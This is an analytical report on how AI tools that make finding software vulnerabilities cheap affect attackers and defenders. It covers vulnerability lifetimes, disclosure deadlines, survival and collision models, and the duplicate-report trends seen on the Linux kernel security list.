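# How long attackers keep the advantage once finding software vulnerabilities becomes cheap

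## The life of a vulnerability and the two windows

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do what its owner forbids, such as hand over another customer's records or run a stranger's commands. An exploit is a program or method that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. Criminals and intelligence services look for vulnerabilities so they can write exploits. Software makers and independent researchers look for them so they can be fixed with a patch, a corrected version of the software. The CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue, gives each known vulnerability its own number, and security people often call an entry "a CVE".

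For most of the history of computing, finding software vulnerabilities was slow and required rare skills. AI systems built on large language models (LLMs) have now made it cheap for both attackers and defenders. Many security researchers expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, because attackers can't use a flaw that everyone has patched. Many of them also expect attackers to gain first, because a patch doesn't protect a machine until it is installed there. How long attackers keep that advantage depends on what happens to a vulnerability between the day a programmer creates it and the day it is gone from the last machine.

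### Five dates

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) describes the life of a vulnerability using five dates: a programmer introduces the flaw, someone finds it, someone makes it public, the developer releases a patch, and the last affected machine installs that patch. The flaw does no harm until someone finds it. Once one person knows of it, the danger depends on who that person is. Between publication and the patch, any attacker can learn of the flaw and users have nothing to install. After the patch, attackers can still use the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed it. Any of these intervals can be zero, and publication never happens if a company patches the flaw silently. The flaw's code lifetime is the time from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it.

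A vulnerability can stay hidden for decades. In 1998, the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, added a networking feature that contained a mistake. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found the mistake in tests 27 years later. OpenBSD now has a patch.

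PHP2Shell shows the later dates better. It is the nickname of two recent flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites, that together let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. *Check Your PHP Version* (David, 2026) relays the PHP Foundation's account of one of them. A developer came across the first signs in 2024, but the fix stalled for months, and in August 2026 AI-assisted research showed how serious the flaw was. PHP's maintainers released fixed versions on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October and the start of mass attacks to shortly after the patch came out. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world, but many servers run outdated versions of PHP, so the fifth date has not arrived and may never.

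The date of discovery is unclear in this case. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the bug since 2024, apparently without realizing how serious it was. People can find a flaw before they understand it, and AI tools speed up both steps.

Until 21 October 2026 the PHP flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no patch exists. Since then it has been an n-day, a vulnerability that is public and has a patch but remains open wherever nobody has installed it. (Usage varies. Carlini and colleagues reserve "zero-day" for flaws that nobody knew about before.)

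A patch may be released in several stages. A chip maker, for example, sends its fix to device makers, who then have to include it in their own updates. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, points out that for users the flaw is fixed only once they install the update. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, also for Project Zero, calls the time between a fix's release and its installation the "patch gap".

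### Ninety days

Someone who finds a flaw and wants it fixed can publish it immediately, which warns users but also helps attackers, or tell only the developer, who may then do nothing. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and gives the developer a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to release a patch before the details become public.

The deadline is meant to put pressure on developers. Project Zero (2019) adopted one because its researchers thought patches were taking too long to reach users. By July 2019 developers had met the deadline, including a 14-day grace period, for 96.9% of the team's reports, and 60 flaws had become public without a patch. The team later added time for users to install patches. Under its *90+30 policy*, the details of a flaw patched within 90 days are published 30 days after the patch, so a patch released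 on day 83 leads to publication on day 113.

*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a 90-day deadline made sense when fixes moved at human speed and nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic thinks neither assumption still holds. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will publish after 30 days if they are of high or critical severity and after 45 days otherwise. Project Zero dropped its extra 30 days on 13 November 2026, and Silvanovich's schedule cuts the deadline itself to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team is cutting it gradually because software makers it consulted warned that an abrupt cut would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while developers were still speeding up their repairs.

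### One flaw on one machine, and a whole sector

The exposure window is the period during which an attacker can use one vulnerability against one system. It opens once the system runs the flawed software and some attacker has a working exploit. It closes when the owner installs the patch or switches off the flawed part of the software. If the owner of a web server vulnerable to PHP2Shell updated it on 21 October, the exposure window was at least four days long; if the owner waited until 21 November, it was at least 35 days. These are minimums because attackers may have had the exploit before anyone saw them use it. If the owner installs the patch before any attacker has an exploit, there is no exposure window for that flaw. The term goes back to the security writer Bruce Schneier's "window of exposure", which Alexopoulos and colleagues apply to all affected systems together, from the introduction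 of the flaw to the last installation of the patch.

The attacker-advantage window is the period during which cheap discovery helps attackers more than defenders across a whole sector, such as hospitals or the users of a web browser. A flaw is usable if attackers have a working exploit for it and some of the sector's machines are still vulnerable to it. The window ends when the sector's attackers hold fewer usable flaws than they did before discovery became cheap, provided the number then stays down. That lasting state is a defense-favoring equilibrium.

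Little's law, a result from queueing theory, connects the two windows. It holds that the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which items arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. Applied to an average machine in the sector:

usable flaws open on the machine = new usable flaws per year × average exposure window in years

Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers used to gain five usable flaws a year against such a machine, and that each stayed open for 73 days, a fifth of a year. On average the machine then had one usable flaw open at any moment. If cheap discovery raises the rate to twenty a year, the average exposure window has to fall below about 18 days before the attackers are worse off than they were. Patching twice as fast, a considerable achievement for most organisations, would still leave twice as many usable flaws open as before. The law describes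 long-run averages, so it is only a rough guide while the rate is still climbing, but it implies that a sector can shorten every exposure window and still have more usable flaws open than before. The advantage passes to defenders when exposure windows shrink faster than the supply of new exploits grows, or when that supply runs out.

### What AI can find in late 2026

The fullest account of AI's abilities in this field is a November 2026 survey by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, which draws on more than 50,000 papers, company reports and incident disclosures. They rated what AI systems had done on real software, excluding results that came only from benchmarks. Their scale, borrowed from self-driving cars, sets each level by how much of the work a human still does. They applied it separately to discovering a flaw, validating it (proving that it is real, usually with an input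 that triggers it), patching it, and checking the patch. By October 2025, AI agents had discovered, validated and patched flaws in real programs with no human intervention. By November 2026, agents were discovering and validating flaws about as accurately as human experts, including agents running on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some agents had also picked their own targets. The evidence for patching is thinner. Only systems open to selected partners have patched flaws as accurately as experts, and few developers publish how many of their AI-written patches prove correct.

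The survey's firmest figure on accuracy comes from Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of them. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Most of the reported flaws were therefore real, but the model often overrated their severity. These figures don't measure how many flaws the model missed, since nobody knows how many remain in the code.

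Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw, or a few hundred dollars each. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but no one could have known beforehand which run would find it. In August 2025, finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, spent an average of about $152 per task. Falling costs have already changed the workload of professional vulnerability researchers. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it used to find a few a year.

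The number of public vulnerability records has also grown. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. It is uncertain how much of the increase is due to AI. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 list an AI system as the finder, but most list no tool at all, so the true share is probably much higher.

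### Why the advantage might change hands

A tool that both sides can buy should favour attackers at first and defenders later. CERT-EU, the computer security team of the EU institutions, gives the main reason for the early advantage in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. An attacker needs only one working exploit and can ignore failed attempts, while defenders have to check every finding, fix each flaw correctly, and test the patch before they install it. Discovery speeds up at once, but the rest of that work still depends on people. By late May 2026, developers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to them. Defenders gain over time because a patch that everyone has installed permanently removes the flaw, and developers can search new code before they release it, when no attacker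 has seen it. Carlini and colleagues point to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for securing open-source software. The comparison is encouraging but not conclusive, because it holds only if old flaws run out faster than programmers write new ones and patches eventually reach the machines.

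The records so far are inconclusive. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time developers take to fix a reported flaw, or in the time from publication to the first listed attack. The survey suggests that defenders may have kept up with the extra findings, or that attackers may not yet be using the tools at scale.

Nobody can count the flaws that attackers are holding, so an estimate of the attacker-advantage window has to start from things that researchers can measure or at least bound:

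- the code lifetime of vulnerabilities, which shows how long flaws have stayed out of sight;
- the rate of collision, or rediscovery, in which two independent parties find the same flaw. If collisions are rare, a flaw that a defender finds and fixes is seldom one that an attacker was holding;
- the latent stock, meaning the flaws in existing software that nobody has yet found, and whether fixing makes a dent in it;
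- the head start, the time during which defenders can use a discovery tool that attackers cannot;
- the time from report to patch, along with the backlog of flaws that developers know about and have not fixed;
- the time-to-exploit, counted in days from publication or patch to the first observed attack. It is negative when the attack comes first, as with PHP2Shell, where it was minus four;
- the patch half-life, which is the time until half of the affected systems have installed a patch, and the unpatchable share, the fraction that never will.

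Several of these differ widely between sectors, so the window of attacker advantage will be longer in some sectors than in others. Anthropic has shortened its deadlines, but it will agree a separate timeline with the vendor where software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure.

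## How long flaws stay hidden

When software flaws were slow to find, the delay protected people who ran flawed software. They are losing that protection as flaws become easier to find, and how much they stand to lose depends on how long flaws used to stay hidden. Published estimates range from 34 days to almost seven years, mostly because researchers chose different start and end points.

Alexopoulos and colleagues measured code lifetimes in eleven open-source projects written in C and C++. *Security bug lifetime* (Kees Cook, 2016) did much the same for the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on servers and Android phones. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) also covered the kernel but counted bugs of every sort, only 158 of which had a CVE number. RAND, a US research institute, obtained rarer data: the records of a group that finds flaws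 and keeps them secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used those records to work out how long such flaws stay secret. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) uses "lifetime" in yet another sense.

| Study | What it timed | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source projects | change that introduced the flaw | change that fixed it | mean 4.1 years, median 3.0 |
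| Cook | 557 Linux kernel CVEs, 2011–2016 | kernel release with the flaw | kernel release with the fix | mean about 5 years |
| Qu | about 125,000 Linux kernel bugs, 2005–2025 | change that introduced the bug | change that fixed it | mean 2.1 years, median 0.7 |
| Ablon and Bogart | 127 secret exploits, 2002–2016 | private discovery | publication by an outsider | mean 6.9 years, median 5.1 |
| Przymus and colleagues | 22,700 CVEs in 9,800 projects | first public mention | project's last change mentioning the CVE | median 34 days |

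The 34 days measure how long developers take to repair a flaw that is already public, not how long flaws stay hidden. The term "CVE lifetime" is ambiguous, since it may refer to this figure or to one about thirty times as long.

### Dating a mistake that nobody noticed

Most open-source developers keep their code in a system called git, which stores every change, or commit, with its date. The commit that fixed a flaw is fairly easy to find, because developers often mention the CVE number in it or a public database links to it. Alexopoulos and colleagues could match about half of the 11,959 CVEs in their projects to a fix this way. The commit that introduced the flaw is much harder to find, since the programmer who wrote it didn't know it had a flaw.

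Their method relies on a git command called "blame", which shows which commit last changed a given line. They took the lines that each fix removed and the lines next to those it added, looked up the last change to each, and averaged the dates, giving more weight to commits that accounted for more lines:

estimated introduction date = sum of (lines blamed on a commit × date of that commit) ÷ total lines blamed

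If a fix replaced three lines, two dating from January 2014 and one from January 2017, the estimate is January 2015.

The estimate for a single flaw is poor, with errors that have a standard deviation of more than 900 days. But some estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel out over many flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked this on 1,171 flaws that maintainers or other researchers had already traced to their origin. The true average lifetime was 1,248 days, and the method's estimate was 117 days too high. An earlier technique, which used the most recent of the blamed dates, was 347 days too low. The figure of about four years is therefore probably right to within a few months for the flaws in the sample.

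The mean time a flaw stayed hidden varied widely between projects. It was 2.1 years for Chromium, the code on which Google's Chrome browser is built, 3.7 for Firefox and 4.7 for the Linux kernel. It was 7.1 years for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, 7.9 for PHP and 8.7 for tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Chromium, Firefox and Linux account for most of the flaws, which lowers the overall mean. The mean is 5.3 years if each of the eleven projects counts equally.

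Cook had an easier job, because Ubuntu's security team had already traced the origins of the kernel's flaws. Cook found that flaws lasted about five years on average, as Jonathan Corbet had in a smaller study in 2010. Severe flaws weren't found any sooner. The 34 that Ubuntu rated "high" had lasted 6.4 years on average, against 5.0 for those it rated "low". Cook dated older flaws to 2005, when the kernel's git history begins, so the true average is somewhat higher.

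All these measures count the time until the developers fix the flaw, but someone else may have known about it long before. Cook names two kernel flaws that people had boasted about or advertised for sale before the developers knew of them. Code lifetime includes both the years in which nobody knew of a flaw and any years in which an attacker did.

### How long a secret lasts

The RAND study is about the second of those periods. Its data came from a group that Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY to protect the group's identity. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. BUSBY's files covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016.

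For each exploit, the hidden period begins on the day a BUSBY researcher found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting, and ends when an outsider makes the flaw public. Building the exploit took a median of 22 days from the start of that period. Three analysts searched vulnerability databases and mailing lists for the date each flaw became public, spending 30 to 45 minutes per flaw. They counted a flaw as public if anyone had described the bug publicly, even without realising that it was a security problem.

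Many of the flaws were still secret when the study closed in March 2016. An average over only the published ones would be too low, because the flaws that last longest are the least likely to have reached their end. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The usual solution is survival analysis, and Ablon and Bogart used its standard tool, the Kaplan-Meier estimator. Each time a flaw becomes public, the estimated share of surviving secrets is multiplied by

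1 − (flaws published at that age ÷ flaws still secret and under observation just before that age)

Suppose BUSBY holds ten flaws. One becomes public after a year, which leaves 90% still hidden. Two others were found only eighteen months before the study closed, so they leave the count at eighteen months. Another becomes public after two years, when seven flaws remain in the count, and the estimate falls to 90% × 6/7, or 77%. Counting the two recent flaws as still hidden at two years would have given 80%, and leaving them out altogether would have given 75%.

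By this method, a quarter of BUSBY's flaws were public within 1.51 years and half within 5.07, while a quarter were still secret after 9.53 years. Some flaws were still secret when the study ended, so the curve never reaches zero and doesn't yield a mean. To get one, Ablon and Bogart fitted an exponential curve, which can be extended past the end of the study, and arrived at 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84. That interval is the uncertainty about the average. Their summary describes it as the likely life of "any given exploit", which can't be right if a quarter of the flaws were public within about a year and a half.

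The study found nothing that predicted whether a flaw would have a long or short life. Flaws in open-source software lasted 6.5 years on average and flaws in closed-source software 6.9, a difference well within the margin of error. With only 127 exploits, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

### The exponential model

Ablon and Bogart and Alexopoulos and colleagues all ended up with the same simple curve:

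S(t) = exp(−t/T)

S(t) is the share of flaws still hidden after t years, and T is the average time a flaw stays hidden. The curve follows from the assumption that every hidden flaw has the same constant risk of discovery, 1/T per year. The hidden share therefore falls by the same fraction each year, as in radioactive decay.

With T = 4 years, the share of flaws still hidden after one year is exp(−1/4), or 78%, so searchers find 22% in the first year. They find half within 2.8 years. The data of Alexopoulos and colleagues fit this curve closely. In their sample, developers had fixed 20% of the flaws within 376 days, against a predicted 22%, and the measured and predicted shares differ by at most 2.5 percentage points at the ages the study compares. The fit holds up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of the flaws. RAND's data fit less closely. With T = 6.9 years, the curve predicts that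 a quarter of the flaws will be public after 2.0 years, half after 4.8 and three quarters after 9.6. The measured times are 1.5, 5.1 and 9.5 years.

If the risk of discovery is constant, a flaw that has survived ten years is no more likely to come to light next year than one written yesterday, and its expected remaining wait is still T. So if BUSBY had picked flaws at random from the same software, their average time in secret should have matched the average code lifetime, even though the count starts partway through a flaw's life. BUSBY's flaws stayed secret almost three years longer. One reason may be that the BUSBY estimate uses survival analysis, which accounts for flaws that nobody has published yet, while Alexopoulos and colleagues could only count flaws that developers had fixed. The software was also different, as more than half of BUSBY's exploits were for closed-source products.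 BUSBY's researchers may also have found flaws that other people's methods tend to miss.

### Ten times as much searching

The model gives a first estimate of the effect of cheap discovery. If search becomes ten times as intense, the yearly risk of discovery rises tenfold and T, the average time a flaw stays hidden, falls from 4 years to 0.4, or less than five months. The share of flaws found within a year is then 1 − exp(−2.5), or 92%.

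In the first year, more than four times as many flaws from the existing stock would be found as before. The model doesn't separate flaws found by attackers from those found by defenders.

The 92% depends on extra searching raising the risk for every flaw by the same factor. That would be true if all flaws were equally easy to find. Alexopoulos and colleagues lean towards that view because they found no significant difference in lifetime between types of flaw within any one project. In Qu's much larger collection of kernel bugs, however, lifetimes did differ by type. Race conditions, errors that appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way, lasted 5.1 years on average, while null-pointer errors, in which a program tries to use a memory address that isn't there, lasted 2.2 years.

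The distribution of Qu's bugs isn't exponential either. If it were, with a mean of 2.1 years, developers would find 38% of bugs within a year, and 0.9% would last more than ten years. The actual figures were 57% and 4.2%. A mixture of easy and hard bugs would produce this excess of both short and long lifetimes. Cook's data may contain a similar mixture. A reader of the post plotted the lifetimes and found that the most common year for a fix was the first, followed by the eighth.

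One of Qu's hard cases was a mistake in the kernel's packet-filtering code that gradually leaked memory. A fix for a different bug introduced it in August 2006, and it stayed until August 2025. To trigger it, a developer had to run one particular test in a loop for about twenty minutes, so even ten times as many people running ordinary tests might never have seen it.

If the extra searching reaches only half of the flaws and the other half are still found at the old rate, the estimated share found in the first year drops from 92% to 57%, the average of 92% for the first half and 22% for the second.

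Fuzzers provide a historical test because open-source projects adopted modern versions around 2016, and automated searching increased enormously. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average age of fixed flaws to rise at first, as fuzzers found old ones, and then to fall. They compared Linux memory errors, the kind of flaw fuzzers are best suited to finding, with other Linux flaws. They saw no difference between the two trends, and neither showed the expected rise and fall.

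Old flaws may have kept turning up because the techniques for finding them kept changing. In the kernel's USB drivers, one researcher reported a batch of flaws found by fuzzing in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different team then used a new tool to find more in versions that others had already fuzzed extensively. But the comparison may also understate what fuzzers achieved. By the time of the study, developers had fixed more than 3,000 Linux bugs found by the fuzzer syzkaller, and most of them weren't in the data because they never received a CVE number.

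Qu's figures for different parts of the kernel better support the idea that searching shortens bugs' lifetimes. Bugs in graphics drivers lasted 1.4 years on average, which Qu attributes to dedicated fuzzing, while bugs in drivers for CAN bus, a network used in cars, lasted 4.2 years. Some of that gap may be due to the age of the code, since newer code can't contain very old bugs.

### What the averages leave out

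A more basic problem with code lifetimes is that researchers can measure them only for flaws that someone has found. In a hypothetical project, programmers add flaws at a steady rate, and each flaw stays hidden for ten years on average. After ten years, searchers have found only 37% of the flaws. The flaws they are finding at that point average 4.2 years old, because none can be older than the project. After twenty years, that average has risen to 6.9 years, even though the programmers and searchers work just as before.

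Real lifetimes have been rising too, by 43 days a year across the projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied. They think it more likely that the code itself is getting older, with new flaws arriving at least as fast as developers remove old ones, than that developers are working through a shrinking stock of old flaws. A shrinking stock should have changed the shape of the curve, which stayed exponential. In Firefox, where the average age of the code fell slightly, lifetimes also fell. More encouragingly, flaws are younger when fixed than the average line of code around them, and in Chromium the gap has been widening, a possible sign that the oldest code is slowly becoming free of flaws.

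The good fit of the exponential curve also limits how wrong the four-year figure can be. The real curve tails off gradually, whereas the invented project's would stop abruptly at the project's age. Ten years is therefore probably too long for flaws that people and fuzzers could find. But the data don't include flaws that those methods couldn't find, and there could be a great many of them.

Sorting flaws by the year programmers introduced them creates the opposite problem. Qu reports that developers found none of the kernel bugs from 2010 within a year, and 69% of those from 2022. Qu sees real progress in this, but warns that bugs from 2022 can't yet have lasted ten years, which makes recent averages look better than they are. The zero for 2010 is hard to believe. Qu identified bugs by a tag that kernel developers add to a fix to name the commit that caused the bug. Probably few of them used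 the tag in 2010 and 2011, so quick fixes from those years would be missing. The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks.

RAND's figure depends on data from a single seller, BUSBY. Ablon and Bogart looked for other sources of data and got none. Ablon's slides, also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, list 55 of the 207 exploits under Microsoft and 39 under Linux, a mix that presumably reflects what BUSBY's customers wanted. Exploits from other sellers, or from criminals with other targets, could have quite different lifespans, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that.

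Two omissions also affect the 6.9-year average, in opposite directions. BUSBY held back 20 to 30 exploits connected with current operations, which were presumably still secret and would have lengthened the average. The analysis also leaves out 21 flaws that developers had removed by accident while rewriting code. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits end this way, through ordinary changes to the software rather than because somebody else finds the flaw. An exploit that no longer works on the current version is much less useful to an attacker, so its useful life is shorter than the time its flaw stays secret.

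The figure people quote for how often outsiders found the same flaws as BUSBY, about 5.7% a year, comes from the same exploits but measures something different.

### The age of what AI finds

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI finds flaws that fuzzers missed, so its effects may be larger than the modest ones the fuzzing record would suggest. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026) quotes a description of how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 reads code, looks at past fixes to find similar mistakes that nobody corrected, and works out which input would break a particular piece of logic. In projects that had been running fuzzers for years, it found high-severity flaws, some of them decades old. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) reports flaws in a library that had been through millions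 of processor-hours of fuzzing and more than two decades of audits.

Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD that had stayed hidden for 27 years. Under the exponential model, only about one flaw in 850 should stay hidden that long if T = 4 years, compared with one in 22 at tcpdump's T of 8.7 years. Mythos Preview reported several dozen other findings in OpenBSD, so one flaw of that age is unremarkable if OpenBSD resembles tcpdump. If it resembles the average project, the old data leave out a class of long-lived flaws that AI can now find.

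The ages of all the flaws developers fix would be better evidence of which it is than a few famous cases, because people write about the oldest flaws and not the typical ones. Qu's count provides a baseline from just before the large increase in AI findings. Of the kernel bugs fixed in 2024 and 2025, 60% were at most two years old and 6.5% were more than ten. If AI is clearing out old flaws, the share older than ten years should rise sharply in 2026 and 2027, and the average lifetime of fixed flaws should rise with it. The average would fall only later, once the old flaws were gone and developers were catching new ones soon after writing them.

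## How often two searchers find the same flaw

When searching for software flaws costs less, attackers and defenders both find more of them. How much attackers gain depends on how often defenders find the same flaws, because once defenders fix a flaw, attackers who had found it can no longer use it.

### A model with 1,000 flaws

Suppose the software that a sector runs contains 1,000 flaws. Attackers find a share *a* of them and defenders find a share *d*. Neither side's search affects the other's, and defenders immediately fix everything they find. Attackers are left with the flaws they found minus the ones that defenders also found:

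usable zero-days = 1,000 × a × (1 − d)

If both sides have equally good tools, *a* and *d* are the same:

| Share each side finds | Attackers find | Defenders find the same flaw | Attackers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 80% | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 95% | 950 | 902.5 | 47.5 |

When each side finds only 5% of the 1,000 flaws in this model, they rarely find the same ones, and attackers keep about 48 of their 50, the ones defenders missed. As both sides' tools improve, the number attackers keep rises to a peak of 250, when each side finds half the flaws, and then falls. At 95%, attackers find 950 flaws but again keep only about 48. Attackers therefore end up worse off than they started only when each side finds more than 95% of the flaws.

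Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), which models ground invasions and cyberattacks that use software flaws. In both models, further investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and suggested it might help explain the effects of AI wherever AI mainly increases the scale of something people already do.

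The model favors defenders because it assumes that they fix every flaw they find. If they fix only half of those flaws, attackers keep 375 when each side finds 50% of all flaws, and 499 when each side finds 95%. In that case, the number attackers keep rises as the tools improve, however good the tools become.

In the model, the share of the attackers' flaws that defenders also find equals *d*, so a measured collision rate roughly indicates a sector's position in the table. A rate of 5% would put the sector in the top row, where better tools help attackers.

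### Collisions between human searchers

Criminals don't publish lists of the flaws they hold, so researchers have had to look for duplicate finds among people who keep records, mostly those who report flaws to developers.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment found that 14 of the 182 flaws with a named finder in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. He checked the finders' publications or emailed them to confirm that they had worked separately. Three people reported one of these flaws between 6 May and 7 July 2004, and Microsoft released the patch six days after the third report. Ozment was responding to Eric Rescorla, who had argued that software contains so many flaws that two people will seldom find the same one, so reporting flaws mainly alerts attackers to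 ones they would never have found.

Ozment thought the 7.7% figure was probably too low. Microsoft may not have credited every later finder. Also, hardly anyone reports a flaw that already has a patch, so the count covers only the months when Microsoft was working on a fix.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used a similar method on 2,679 flaws in four open-source projects, nearly all of them rated high or critical, and found that 12.7% had more than one finder. The paper's October 2017 revision lowered its rates for the Chrome and Firefox browsers by about three percentage points each. Many of the duplicates in Chrome's database had turned out to be one person reporting a flaw twice, or Google's automated fuzzing system reporting the same crash more than once. The revised count requires two different parties, though one can be Google's fuzzing system.

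| Source | Flaws | Time allowed for a second find | Share with a second finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | until the patch | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 1,798 | until the patch | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues, Firefox | 472 | until the patch | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 352 | until the patch | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues, OpenSSL | 57 | until the patch | 3.5% |
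| Ablon and Bogart | BUSBY's secret exploits | one year | 5.76% |

The second report usually came soon after the first. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second finder within a month, 9.5% within three months and 10.2% within a year. In Android the shares were 13.9%, 20.2% and 21.9%. In both projects, more than 60% of the first year's collisions happened in the first month. This may be partly because people were using similar methods at the same time. But developers were also fixing the flaws, and each fix stopped the count for that flaw, so collisions that would have happened later don't appear in the data.

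The OpenSSL figure is based on two duplicates, and the project's records are incomplete. For example, they credit only a Google researcher with finding Heartbleed, a serious flaw disclosed in 2014. The flaw had been in the code for years when the researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other.

Two searchers may also be less likely to find the same flaw when it is severe, and attackers want severe flaws most. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes in which software makers pay for reports of flaws, gave Herr and colleagues figures showing that more than one person had found 16.9% of the flaws in its most severe category, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two.

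RAND's figure of 5.76% a year is the lowest except for OpenSSL's. Herr and colleagues dispute it, and object most to RAND's 90-day figure, which is under 1%. Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the kind of flaw in each sample. BUSBY, the group whose files RAND studied, kept flaws that its researchers could turn into working exploits for paying customers, whereas anyone can report any flaw in Chrome. BUSBY's files are probably the better guide to a skilled attacker who keeps secrets, while Chrome's reports are probably better for an attacker who finds what everyone else finds. None of the three studies could detect a second finder who kept quiet.

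Herr and colleagues also mention evidence from a real attacker's stock, the US National Security Agency hacking tools leaked by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. Of five serious flaws in the leak, one had already turned up in other people's attacks and had a patch. That is 20%, but five flaws is a small sample, and nobody outside the agency knows how typical they were.

### Two figures from the same exploits

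RAND's two best-known results seem to contradict each other. If BUSBY's flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, and the risk of publication was constant, 13.5% of them should have become public each year, but Ablon and Bogart report that outsiders found and published only 5.76% a year.

The 6.9 years is the life expectancy of a single flaw, counted from the day BUSBY found it, while the 5.76% is the share of a stockpile that its owner would have to throw away in a typical year. Ablon and Bogart calculated the percentage by going through BUSBY's files one year at a time, working out what share of the flaws on hand had become public during that year, and removing those flaws before starting on the next.

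Two features of that calculation lower the result. First, the stock included exploits that the 6.9-year estimate leaves out, either because developers had removed the flaws while rewriting code or because the exploits' status was uncertain. These made the stock larger but could not count as collisions. Second, Ablon and Bogart reported the median year, not the average, and the yearly rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. A few years in which many flaws became public shorten the average life of an exploit but barely affect the median rate. The 90-day figure has the same problem. Four periods at 0.87% would add up to about 3.5% a year, well short of 5.76%. For 30-day periods, the median is zero.

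Outsiders published about 40% of BUSBY's flaws over the whole 14 years. A collision rate means little without the length of time it covers. An attacker who needed a flaw for one operation lasting a few weeks had almost no risk of losing it, while one who wanted to keep a flaw for five years had about an even chance of doing so.

All these rates come from the years before AI tools could find flaws. At these rates, human searchers fall near the top of the model's table, where defenders have missed most of the flaws an attacker finds and more searching by both sides mainly helps the attacker.

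### Duplicate reports since AI

The clearest sign that searchers are finding the same flaws more often comes from the Linux kernel. Willy Tarreau, a developer who deals with reports on the kernel's security mailing list, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) in April that the list received two or three reports a week around 2024. Over the following year that rose to about ten, and the increase consisted of worthless AI-generated reports. Since the start of 2026 the list had received five to ten a day, most of them correct. Tarreau said the list had never before received duplicate reports of a bug from different people, but that this now happened every day.

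In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, complained of "enormous duplication" on the list. He blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to his announcement as reproduced in the news item *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*. He advised anyone who finds a bug with AI that "the chances are somebody else found it too", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow*.

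The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now requires anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI to treat it as public, because such bugs tend to reach the security team from several researchers at once, often on the same day. The finder should still not post the code that triggers the bug, and should give it to maintainers only if they ask.

If honest researchers are finding the same flaw on the same day, attackers using the same tools are probably finding it too. A newly found flaw is therefore more urgent for defenders than it used to be, because an attacker may already know about it. Attackers also can't count on keeping a flaw to themselves for long if an ordinary AI tool can find it.

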